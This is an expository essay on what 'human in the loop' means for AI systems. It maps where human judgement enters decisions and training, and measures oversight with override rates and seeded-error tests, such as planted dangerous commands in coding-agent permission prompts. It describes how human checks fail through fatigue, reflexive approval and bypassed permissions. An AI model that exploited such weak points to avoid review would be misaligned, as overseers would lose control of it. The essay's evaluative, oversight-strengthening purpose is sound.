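# Where human influence enters AI systems: single decisions and training cycles

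## What "human in the loop" means: a decision or a training process

"Human in the loop" describes arrangements in which a person takes part in the working of an automated system. Engineers, lawyers and companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) use the phrase, often to reassure. It has two quite different meanings. It can mean that a person approves, changes or stops a particular output, or that people's judgements help train the system and so change its later outputs.

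Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to read chest scans, and the model marks a shadow on one scan as a probable tumour. A radiologist decides that the shadow is an old scar and rejects the diagnosis, so the patient goes home without a biopsy. Her decision affects only this patient, and the model will probably make the same mistake with the next patient who has a similar scar.

A second radiologist spends the same afternoon working for the company that makes the model. He reviews archived scans that the model has read, marks its errors and records the correct labels. The patients on those scans were diagnosed years ago, so his labels change nothing for them, or for the patient in the next room. Some months later, the company trains a new version of the model on his labels and those of many other doctors. His judgement then slightly influences every diagnosis the new version makes, including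 at hospitals he has never visited.

The first radiologist acted at a decision point, a moment when a person can affect one output of a system. The second took part in a training cycle, a repeated process in which people judge a model's outputs, developers train the model on those judgements, and people then judge the new outputs. One person can do both jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist who overrides specific outputs of a diagnostic system and also reports the pattern of errors to those who oversee the wider system. Unlike the override, which takes effect at once, the report has an effect only if somebody acts on it.

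### Training and inference

A diagnostic model of this kind is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Write x for a scan, θ for the parameters and f(x; θ) for the diagnosis that the model gives. In training, developers collect scans x₁ to xₙ with their correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a computer searches for the θ that makes the total error small:

minimise over θ: L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)

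Here L measures how far an output is from its label. Inference means using the finished model, with θ fixed, to produce a diagnosis from a new scan.

The radiologist who labels scans supplies some of the y's, which enter a few terms of a sum that may have many thousands, so she influences the final value of θ. The radiologist who rejects a diagnosis replaces f(x; θ) with her own judgement for a single x, and θ stays the same. If the model received the same scan the next morning, it would ordinarily produce the same wrong diagnosis. The model learns from her correction only if somebody stores it with the scan, checks that she was right, adds the pair to the training data, and trains, tests and installs a new version, none of which happens automatically when she clicks "reject".

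This is why Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, tell readers to ask whether any "human in the loop" refers to training or inference. They point out that the decision systems now in use run on previously trained models. They accept that systems that learn from their users' feedback have a real loop, but say such systems are nowhere near being deployed where the consequences are serious.

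That is not true of all products. Everyday software has learned from its users for years. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gives the examples of a keyboard that predicts the next word and an email service that improves its filter when people mark messages as spam. In those cases, though, a company has built a way for corrections to reach the model. Without one, the default still applies.

Correcting a chatbot during a conversation falls between influencing a single decision and training the model. Later answers often reflect the correction because it is now part of the input. The model's parameters don't change, so a new conversation starts without the correction unless the product saves notes between conversations.

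### How one phrase came to cover both

Control engineers were the first to draw the loop, and theirs was physical. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator such as a motor or valve changes the thing measured, and the sensor measures again. Thomas Sheridan's history of the field, *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. In the second, engineers modelled the entire closed loop with the human operator as one of its parts.

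Sheridan called a looser arrangement supervisory control. In the definition Rahwan quotes, one or more people program a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually, while the computer runs the control loop itself. It suits a machine on the seabed, where a distant operator may see things too late to steer by hand but can still set goals and step in.

Wilson and colleagues redraw a figure from a 1978 report on undersea machines by Sheridan and two co-authors, in which the circuit between sensor and actuator includes a person. They call it a real case of a human in the loop. Even engineers used the term inconsistently, however. In the process plants described in the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), the operator becomes part of the control loop by switching to manual. On that reading, an operator who only watches the dials is not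 in the loop.

Diagnosis fits this picture badly because information reaches a diagnostic system from many places, and the decision does not routinely go back to them. Wilson and colleagues therefore conclude that these systems contain no loop for a person to be in. Sheridan (1984) similarly excluded computer aids for medical diagnosis from his definition in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*.

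*Keeping an Eye on AI* takes the opposite view, modeling oversight as a control loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because whether oversight forms a loop depends on what the overseer gets to see. A radiologist who hears how her patients fared and adjusts how closely she checks the model is part of a loop, but one who never hears again about the readings she signs off is only making a series of separate decisions.

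The other meaning, a training process, came from machine learning. Its simplest form, in Rahwan's account, is the use of human workers to label training data. In active learning, developers train a model on a few labelled examples, the program selects the unlabelled cases on which the model is least certain, a person labels those, and training runs again. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, which matters when labelling requires a specialist. In interactive machine learning, people may also correct outputs, rank them or demonstrate the task, and they share control over how the model learns. Training on people's preferences between outputs, now common for chatbots, belongs to the same group of methods.

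These are loops, but the person in them works on the next version of the model. Rahwan uses the phrase for both time scales when he asks who will answer for a system's mistakes. His examples are a drone operator in a tight control loop and programmers in a much slower one, developing a self-driving car over several years.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, the phrase also came to mean a person who must authorise an attack. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task with little direction, now inherits roles from three fields. Aviation contributes the duty to prevent harm, and weapons the duty to authorise consequential actions. Machine learning contributes the possibility that developers will train later models on what the user does. When an agent asks for permission to delete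 a file and the user clicks "approve", the click decides what happens to that file and may also become a training example.

Active learning, learning from human feedback and approval steps in business software do different jobs. An approval step can stop a payment today, which active learning cannot do however well it is integrated. Some current writing treats all three as one practice. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, say the techniques are scattered because they lack a common framework, but the difference in their jobs is a simpler explanation.

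### What the competing definitions include

Legal writing mostly uses the term for single decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision" made in conjunction with an algorithm. This includes a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool on a patient, a commander who declines to engage a recommended target, and a lawyer who changes the search terms of a document-review program halfway through. The person doesn't have to do the job well, so someone who approves everything without reading it still counts.

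Crootof and colleagues adopt this definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think. They read the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, as concerned with human involvement when an algorithm is in use, rather than when it is designed or trained. A Colorado law on facial recognition similarly requires review by trained people with authority to change the decision.

They consider the same definition misleading for writing good rules. People choose a system's design, select its training data, frame the question it answers and act on the result, but when the law covers only the last step, it leaves out all of these people. Under this definition, whether a human is in the loop also depends on how one defines the task. If an elevator's task is to move to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since the elevator operators left, but if the task includes choosing the floor,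 every passenger is in the loop.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that any regulatory definition of autonomous weapons should focus on selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build and train systems that recommend targets, although those recommendations can have lethal results. The narrow definition likewise puts the second radiologist outside the loop, however many diagnoses his labels affect.

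*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, covers both kinds of involvement with two terms. It defines "human-in-the-loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and "human-on-the-loop" as the capability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system in operation. The word "every" makes the first term stricter than the lawyers' definition, since a doctor who reviews one case in fifty would not satisfy it. The second term is oddly broad because it covers both someone who shaped the system before release and someone watching it now.

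Other writers use "on the loop" for a person who can step in but does not have to, without referring to design. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that "in the loop" now describes both an annotator labelling examples for active learning and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose dropping the spatial metaphor and sorting people's roles during operation by whether the system could produce its output without them.

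In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) instead ask who is in charge. They call a video recommender human-in-the-loop because the AI decides what to show and takes people's corrections as input. They contrast this with a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes. An AI system suggests that she reconsider. The physician may keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or change it because she had not known about the diabetes. They call this AI-in-the-loop because she makes the decision and treatment would continue without the software.

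Because of this difference, the recommender can be tested largely by its accuracy on past cases, but the system that assists the physician should be judged by her patients' outcomes. The distinction does not separate decisions from training, though, because Natarajan and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" both for people who label data for a model and for people who confirm a fraud alert on a live transaction.

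Applied to the two radiologists, the definitions disagree about who is in the loop:

| Definition | Rejects one diagnosis | Labels scans for the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Crootof and colleagues | In the loop | Not in the loop |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | In the loop if she can intervene in every case | "On the loop", if labelling counts as part of the design cycle |
| Natarajan and colleagues | In the loop if the AI makes the diagnosis and she corrects it; if she makes it and the AI advises, the AI is in the loop | In the loop |

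### Three questions for any claim of human involvement

Because the phrase is so imprecise, an assessor does better to ask which output the person could change, when, and how long the change lasts. The first radiologist could change one patient's diagnosis before anyone acted on it, and the change applied only to that patient. The second could not change any current output. His labels began to affect output when the company released the new version, and they will continue to do so for as long as hospitals use that version or a later one trained on the same data.

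A claim that a tool has a human in the loop can be literally true but mean less than it suggests. A supplier may advertise a tool with "doctors in the loop" because doctors labelled its training data, even though nobody at the hospital can stop a wrong diagnosis before it reaches the patient. A reviewer may also see results too late to stop an error. If the hospital's software sends results to patients at noon and the radiologist reviews them at four, she can at best repair the damage and improve later results.

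A hospital may find the third question the hardest to answer on its own. The hospital knows that its radiologists reject some of the model's diagnoses, but perhaps only the supplier knows whether anyone uses those rejections for training. Until the supplier can show that someone does, the assessor should assume that each correction affects only the patient it was made for.

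## How to map where human judgement enters a system

Mapping begins with a single output, such as a moderation system's decision to publish or remove a particular post. Questions about human judgement have definite answers at this level but not for the whole system, because a person may decide one output alone and have no effect on the next.

An invented platform, used here as an example, receives 100,000 posts a month. A model scores each post for how likely it is to break the platform's rules. It publishes posts with low scores and removes those with high scores, which settles 98,000 of them before any person has looked at them. The other 2,000 have scores in between, and the platform keeps each one hidden until a reviewer marks it "keep" or "remove". At the end of the month, engineers retrain the model on the reviewers' verdicts. A policy team writes the rules. Users can appeal against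 a removal, and separate staff hear the appeals.

Large platforms work roughly like this. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a language model that labels content, describes pipelines in which a classifier's confidence determines whether software acts on a post or a person reviews it. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a governance team at TikTok writes a guideline for each kind of problem video, which annotators then use to label videos. The company uses the labels to measure how common the problem is and to train the models that deal with it.

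### Listing the people and testing each one

The next step is to list everyone whose judgement affects the output, and the easiest way is to trace backwards from it. A reviewer removed the post by applying a rule that the policy team wrote. The post reached her because its score fell between the two limits an engineer had set for human review. The score came from a model trained on posts that people had labelled, and a manager approved that version of the model for release. Tracing forwards from the removal adds the appeals staff.

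My description of the platform mentioned reviewers, policy writers and appeals staff, but not the engineer, the labellers or the manager. Supplier descriptions tend to have the same gaps. Leaving out the engineer is a serious omission because she could change the number of posts sent to reviewers from 5,000 a month to 500, or back, by moving the limits. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that even moderation systems with published categories of harm often set their enforcement thresholds using data that nobody outside can see.

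The assessor then puts four questions to each person on the list:

1. Would there be an output without this person?
2. Could the person change it before it takes effect?
3. Does the person's judgement alter later outputs?
4. Can the person revise that judgement after seeing results?

Asking what would happen "without this person" is most useful if we assume that the system is already running and the person does nothing today. Without that assumption, there would be no outputs without the original labellers, but the same is true of the electricians who wired the data centre. The question is also about the role more than the individual. If one reviewer is ill, a colleague takes her posts, but if nobody reviews, the 2,000 posts stay hidden.

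A person is a gate if there would be no output without them. Someone who can stop or change an output that would otherwise take effect holds a veto. Someone who steps in afterwards makes a delayed correction, which changes only later outputs. Someone who sets a limit beforehand and can adjust it in light of results imposes an advance constraint. People whose labels train the next version take part in the training cycle. A person who has no effect on an output does not belong on the map for that output, even if their contract gives them a role in it.

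### Necessary parts and outside correctors

Most of these positions come from Baum and Laux's causal taxonomy, which sorts people by what would happen if they did nothing. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. She is "on the loop" if the process by default always produces an output without her, but she could step in to prevent, modify or override it, or to change the process itself. Baum and Laux call the in-the-loop role constitutive and the on-the-loop role corrective.

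The word "effective" means that a reviewer is a gate if nothing happens to a post until she signs. This settles a common dispute, because a model may write "remove" in a database before any reviewer opens the post, and a supplier may call that the decision. The reviewer counts even if she signs everything unread, as she would under Crootof and colleagues' definition.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a well-known scale of automation in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these levels, because if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

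The platform example shows why they are right. Suppose the reviewers fall behind and reach only 1,500 of the 2,000 uncertain posts. If posts need approval, the other 500 stay hidden and their authors complain. If the platform instead published every uncertain post after a day unless a reviewer objected, the same 500 would go up unread. The reviewers, their training and their screens could be the same in both cases.

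The difference between a gate and a corrector is hard to see in the records. When a corrector intervenes, she is as necessary to that output as a gate would be. A log entry showing that a reviewer removed a post at 14:05 fits either arrangement, so the assessor has to find out what the system does with posts that no reviewer acts on.

A person who holds a veto may watch attentively and decide not to use it. Baum and Laux accept that she makes no causal difference to that output, but they don't regard her as idle, because she would have objected to a bad one. Much of good oversight consists of this kind of watching. If a veto holder on the map has no recorded interventions, she may be doing her job or she may not be paying attention, and it takes measurement to tell which.

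### When the correction arrives

Baum and Laux group correctors by when they act. In synchronous correction, a person can intervene in real time, before the output takes effect. In asynchronous correction, the person reviews what the system has done, perhaps from daily logs or a weekly audit, and adjusts its settings or has it retrained. In anticipatory correction, the person sets limits or authorisations before the system acts.

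Correction is real-time if it happens before a decision takes effect and delayed if it happens afterward. The amount of time that has passed matters little. A moderator who reviews the day's hidden posts at six in the evening is still correcting in real time, because none of them has been published. A moderator who reviews a post ten seconds after publication is making a delayed correction, which comes too late for anyone who has already seen it.

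Only real-time correction can change the decision at hand, because delayed correction comes after the decision and an advance constraint is set before the case exists. A policy team that bans a phrase decides the outcome for every later post containing it, and so affects more posts than any reviewer will. But the team cannot look at one of those posts, see that the author was quoting a threat made against her, and let it through. Baum and Laux place the influence of advance constraints at the level of the process. The person who sets a constraint has to judge whether the range of decisions it permits is acceptable, rather than judging one decision as a reviewer does.

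Every design choice constrains later behaviour, so the category of advance constraint could cover a system's whole history. Three conditions narrow it. The limit must apply to a process already in service, it must suit a particular setting, and the person who sets it must be able to inspect the results and revise it. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design. Asking whether someone can revise a judgement after seeing the results therefore distinguishes an engineer who adjusts the score limits every month from one who fixed them years ago in code that nobody can now change.

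Mapping is harder when one company makes the model and another uses it. The second company sets up, runs and inspects the system within the longer period in which the maker maintains it. A platform that switches moderation off overnight while it changes the limits of a model it bought is therefore still correcting a live system, even though it would call the work configuration.

### Where the process begins and ends

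As with the elevator and its passengers, all these classifications depend on where someone says the process starts and stops. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car, whose driver can hold three positions on the same journey. If the car needs her confirmation to change lanes, she is a gate for lane changes. If it reroutes around traffic by default and she can override the route, she holds a veto over routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, but if she can adjust its sensitivity, she imposes an advance constraint on it.

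On the platform, a person is a gate for 2 per cent of outputs if the process begins when a user submits a post, but for all of them if it begins when a post enters the review queue. The company could publish either figure truthfully, but a reader who saw only "a human decides every case we review" would not know that 98,000 posts a month never enter the queue.

Moving the end of the process has a similar result. Suppose the company says that a removal is provisional until the time for appeal has run out. The appeals staff would then seem to hold a veto, since they can act before the decision is final. The criterion of effect prevents this mistake, because the post disappeared on the day the model removed it. If the post concerned a demonstration that weekend, restoring it ten days later is a separate decision, made after the event. The appeals worker is a gate for the restoration, because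 no post comes back without her, but she has no power over the original removal.

### Whether the judgement is the person's own

Two people in the same causal position can still differ in how they reach their judgements, and Baum and Laux treat this as a separate dimension. In complementary intelligence, the person could in principle form the same judgement without the system, as a judge can weigh a case with or without a computed risk score. In hybrid intelligence, the person needs the system to form the judgement, like a surgeon who can see tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay.

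Either kind can occur in either causal role. The judge and the surgeon are both gates. An operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard is a corrector with an independent view. A clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care is also a corrector, but she may have learned to recognise a patient in danger from years of the system's alerts. If so, her value as a check is doubtful, because her judgement came partly from the system.

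The distinction has limits when applied to the platform. Baum and Laux's test concerns what a reviewer could do. Because she can read a post and form her own view, she counts as complementary, even if she in fact glances at the model's score and copies it. It is therefore worth recording on the map whether she sees the score before she decides, and measuring separately how the score affects her.

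### What the system does with a human answer

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, in which a program runs until it needs a human answer, sends a person a question, and continues with whatever comes back. The idea comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute, where the source of the answers is called an "oracle". The term does not imply wisdom, and the person may be tired, inconsistent or wrong. Unrequested interventions count in the same way as answers.

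Everything then depends on which questions matter. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a real query if different human answers lead to different possible outputs. In symbols, let R(a) be the set of outputs the program could still produce after the answer a. The question is a real query if

R(a) ≠ R(b) for at least two possible answers a and b.

They leave the emergency stop out of this comparison, because a stopped program produces no output. Counting the real queries gives three arrangements:

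- Stopping only ("trivial monitoring"): the program asks no real queries, and the person can halt it or let it finish.
- One final choice ("endpoint action"): the program asks exactly one real query, and the answer is the output.
- Repeated exchange ("involved interaction"): the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand, and computes between the answers.

Their example is a route planner. If a planner offers a single route, the driver can only follow it or ignore it. If it offers the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable routes, she makes the final choice. A third planner might start from "I want to visit my sibling", ask when she must arrive and who is coming along, and then suggest the train.

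The number of questions on the screen is a poor guide to the type. The program could in principle replace a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions, which looks like an exchange, with one choice from a menu of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) options. No driver could read such a menu, so the list is much better for her, but it gives her little more control than a final choice would because her early answers do not affect what the program asks next.

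Chiodo and colleagues prefer repeated exchange where possible. It gives the person more chances to bring in what she knows, and each question reveals something about what the program is doing. They admit that repeated exchange also makes it harder to tell afterwards whose contribution produced the result.

This account and Baum and Laux's taxonomy classify the most common safeguard, the "approve" button, differently. Suppose a payment system prepares a transfer and cannot send it until a clerk approves. For Baum and Laux, the clerk is a gate, a necessary part of the decision. For Chiodo and colleagues, she is a trivial monitor, because she can only stop the transfer, not change its amount or recipient. Both are correct, and an assessor should record both facts, because a company that advertises human control may mean only the power to stop a transfer, while its customers may think a person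 can also change it.

The platform's reviewers do slightly better. Each reviewer makes one final choice, because "keep" and "remove" lead to different outputs and a removal has consequences for the author. The 98,000 posts that the model settles alone involve no human query.

### Two limits of the formal test

Whether a question is a real query depends on the whole computation, as Chiodo and colleagues show with a small puzzle. A program must guess a whole number n, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. It first asks whether m is even. Either answer leaves every n possible, so this is not a real query. It then asks whether k is even. Combined with the answer about m, this answer settles whether n is odd or even, so the second question is a real query. If the program had not asked about m, the question about k would not have ruled out any value of n.

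This seems unfair to whoever answered the question about m. If she had given the opposite answer and everything else had stayed the same, n would have changed from even to odd. An assessor can catch such cases by changing one answer at a time while holding the others fixed, but this method also misses some cases. Suppose two reviewers read a post, one vote is enough to remove it, and both vote for removal. Changing either vote alone makes no difference, although each reviewer had the power to remove the post. Trying both methods is safer wherever several people contribute to one output.

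The other limit is scope. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately exclude human input during training and development, so their classification covers only what a reviewer does to the post she is reviewing. Baum and Laux also concentrate on systems in operation, but they count having a model retrained as delayed correction. Neither account covers the workers who labelled the first training set. The question about later outputs is meant to include these workers.

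### The platform's map

The table takes one output, the platform's first decision on a post, and applies the four questions to each role.

| Role | Output without them? | Change it before it takes effect? | Alter later outputs? | Revise after seeing results? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, deciding a held post | No | Yes | Not by the decision itself | No | Gate |
| Same reviewer, as a source of training labels | Yes | No | Yes, from the next version | Only if engineers correct the label and retrain | Training cycle |
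| Policy team | Yes, under the existing rules | No | Yes | Yes | Advance constraint |
| Engineer who sets the score limits | Yes | No | Yes, at once | Yes | Advance constraint |
| Appeals staff | Yes | No | Yes, by restoring the post | They act only after the result | Delayed correction; gate for the restoration |
| Labellers of the first training set | Yes | No | Yes, while engineers still train on their labels | Rarely | Training cycle |
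| Manager who approves releases | Yes, from the old version | No | Yes | Yes, by returning to the old version | Gate for the new version only |

The reviewer has two rows on the map because a single click decides whether a post appears and, a few weeks later, becomes one of 2,000 examples the model learns from. If the company stopped the monthly retraining, she would do the same work but have only one row.

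She might hold another position if the company also asked her to watch for patterns in the model's mistakes. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both take part in a process and oversee it, but they warn that someone who has to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest that someone who does not work the queue should examine the aggregate results.

The row for the policy team leaves out a delay. If the team changes a rule on the first of the month, the reviewers apply it to the queue that morning. The model keeps deciding its 98,000 posts by the old rule, because rule changes reach it only through the reviewers' verdicts. Even the next version will have been trained on only one month of examples under the new rule. Some newer systems shorten this delay. Chakrabarti and colleagues' model takes a written policy as input with each post, so a change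 in the text can take effect without retraining. Chen and colleagues give one of their labelling models the guideline, split into parts, and mark a video as a violation if it breaks any part. A writer who adds a part to the guideline can therefore only increase the number of violations.

No row gives anyone a gate or a veto over the 98,000 posts. People shape those decisions beforehand and repair some of them afterwards.

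### How maps go wrong

The most common mistake is to count job titles. A platform with 300 "content reviewers" may not have 300 people exercising judgement, because large platforms mostly do not allow frontline reviewers any discretion, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues. Policy teams write black-and-white codes so that different reviewers, and the models trained to predict their decisions, will give the same answer. Under a strict code, reviewers decide very little, and most of the judgement lies with the people who wrote the code.

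Some reviewers don't affect what happens to the posts they check. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model labels a sample of content and trained professionals check some of the labels. The company uses the results only to estimate how much violating content people see. The labels trigger no action against any post or user, and the labelling model is separate from the enforcement models. A professional who corrects a label improves the estimate, which may matter a good deal if an executive reads it and changes a rule.

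Some people also have more influence than their job titles suggest. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on two engineers' diaries of building a customer-support chatbot and interviews with eight AI specialists. It found that decision authority often extended beyond people's formal roles. The chatbot's first version gave answers that didn't match how support staff solved problems, so the engineers rebuilt it around knowledge written by people and gave the staff a web page for updating topics. A map would therefore show these employees imposing advance constraints on what the chatbot tells everyone, even though an organisation chart would show only that they answer customers. The evidence is largely self-reported and comes from one project and a small set of interviews, but it is reason enough to ask who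 has editing rights before asking who holds which job title.

Chen and colleagues' system also includes people who affect a great many labels but whose work the word "annotator" does not describe. They chose the example videos that its most automated labeller consults to find the boundaries of each rule, up to 96 for sexually suggestive content and 12 for poor-quality content. They also wrote the expanded definitions it can consult, one of which grew from 26 words to nearly 1,000. The system reduced the human labelling needed by between 27 and 85 per cent, depending on the type of content, so a map drawn before its introduction would now show annotators producing labels that a machine produces.

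Maps also tend to leave out contracted labellers, who don't appear on a company's own staff list. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes outsourced moderators as a "shadow workforce" and reports that researchers rarely question the workers who operate these systems directly, in part by design. Yet Chen and colleagues trained their first labelling models on between 1 million and 5 million human-labelled videos for each type of problem. Those models, which are too large to run on every upload, then produced training data for the smaller models that moderate the platform. An annotator's judgement can therefore pass through two models before it affects a user's video, and her contract may have ended by then. To include these labellers, the assessor should ask who labelled each training dataset, under which instructions and for which employer.

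The last mistake is to treat an ignored answer as influence. Suppose the platform's form also asks reviewers to rate the severity of each violation from 1 to 5, but the software removes the post whatever the rating. The request for a rating is not a real query, even if the reviewers think hard about it and the company describes it as human assessment of severity. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a program could even invert the answers it receives. A program could also ask a person for the sum of one and one. If it used the answer, it would pass the formal test without adding any human judgement. Chiodo and colleagues also observe that it is easy to show that a human is present but much harder to verify how much the system will require of her. Wilson and colleagues would call a human role with no evident effect on decisions probable humanwashing, their term for using a human presence to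 make a system look better than it is.

A simple check is to run a copy of the system twice on the same post, with opposite human answers. If the result is the same for every post tried, the answer probably doesn't affect decisions about individual posts. The assessor should then find out whether the platform stores the answers, because a severity rating that doesn't affect the current decision could still be used later as a training label.

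## How to measure human influence on single decisions

A map lists the people who could change an output, but an assessor has to measure how often they do and whether their changes improve it. The assessor can count overrides, plant errors to see whether people catch them, calculate how closely final actions follow the machine's signals, or compare results with and without the person or the machine. Each method takes more work than the one before, and counting overrides, the easiest, is close to useless on its own.

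### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. Suppose a coding agent asks a developer to approve 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous. If she reviews them perfectly, she rejects only those 10, and her override rate is 1 per cent. A colleague who rejects 10 commands at random has the same rate, but he will probably approve all 10 dangerous ones. Someone who approves everything unread has a rate of 0 per cent, only one percentage point lower.

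The general relationship is:

override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of outputs that are bad, c is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of good outputs that she rejects. A log of decisions supplies only the left-hand side. An override rate of 3 per cent could come from a reviewer who catches every error in a system that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, or from one who misses every error and rejects about 3 per cent of the good outputs.

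Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these permission prompts and reject 3 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

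That contrast shows that the same product can get people to push back. It is weaker evidence that they neglect the single commands, because there is more to disagree with in a plan. A developer may reject a sound plan because she wants a different design, but she rarely has a view on how a program should list the files in a folder.

The override rate also excludes actions that nobody reviews. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off. The 97 per cent figure doesn't count commands that run this way. If users switch off the prompts they find boring, the override rate on the remaining prompts could rise while they review less.

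A change in the rate over time is somewhat more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviewers disagree less as a session goes on or as the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Either pattern may mean their attention is fading. But reviewers would also disagree less with an agent that had improved, so the assessor needs some cases with known right answers to tell the two apart.

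### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. It measures c directly.

For Anthropic's study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were joining a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no harm.

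The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
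| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column helps show how much a person would add to the classifier's check, which a comparison of 13.6 and 89 does not. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that the classifier found doubtful, but the study did not test this.

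The share of testers who caught the planted command also fell as the session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the likely explanation, but the post does not say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If it did not, some of the fall may come from differences between the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late.

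Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. A gap as wide as 13.6 to 89 would probably remain after correcting for both effects, but its size in ordinary use is unknown.

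The more serious omission is f, the share of harmless commands that each side blocks. A check that blocked everything would catch 100 per cent of dangerous commands but be worthless. Anthropic says that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but does not say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, studied how radiologists respond to an AI system's suggested rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The details here come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms. The AI's suggestions were right for the first 10, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.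 Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

The study compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, not with no suggestion, so those drops include both the loss of good advice and the effect of bad advice. The "AI" was also simulated, and it made far more errors than a hospital would accept. Even so, it is striking that very experienced readers got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

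An AI's failure to give a warning can also mislead people. In another mammography experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Readers also looked at those cases less. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its lack of a warning, without adequate checking. It therefore produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A test that plants only false alarms will not detect errors of omission.

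### Turning test results into an error count

Seeded errors are more useful when combined with the override rate. Suppose clerks review 2,000 payments a month with a machine's recommendation on the screen, and an assessor adds 40 payments that the machine has wrongly cleared. The clerks stop 30 of them, so c, the share of wrongly cleared payments they catch, is about 75 per cent. With only 40 seeded errors, the true figure could be between about 60 and 86 per cent.

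The assessor also needs p, the machine's error rate. To estimate it, a second team judges a random sample of the real payments without seeing the machine's recommendation. These blind labels suggest that the machine is wrong about 4 per cent of the time. The clerks reject 5 per cent of real payments, or 100 a month, but that rate alone doesn't show how many rejections are correct or how many errors the clerks miss. If they catch 75 per cent of the 80 real errors, 60 of the rejections are correct, 40 stop good payments by mistake, and 20 bad payments still go out.

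The calculation fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as invented mistakes often are. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. In the mammography experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and reviewers who see one error in a thousand cases may well behave differently.

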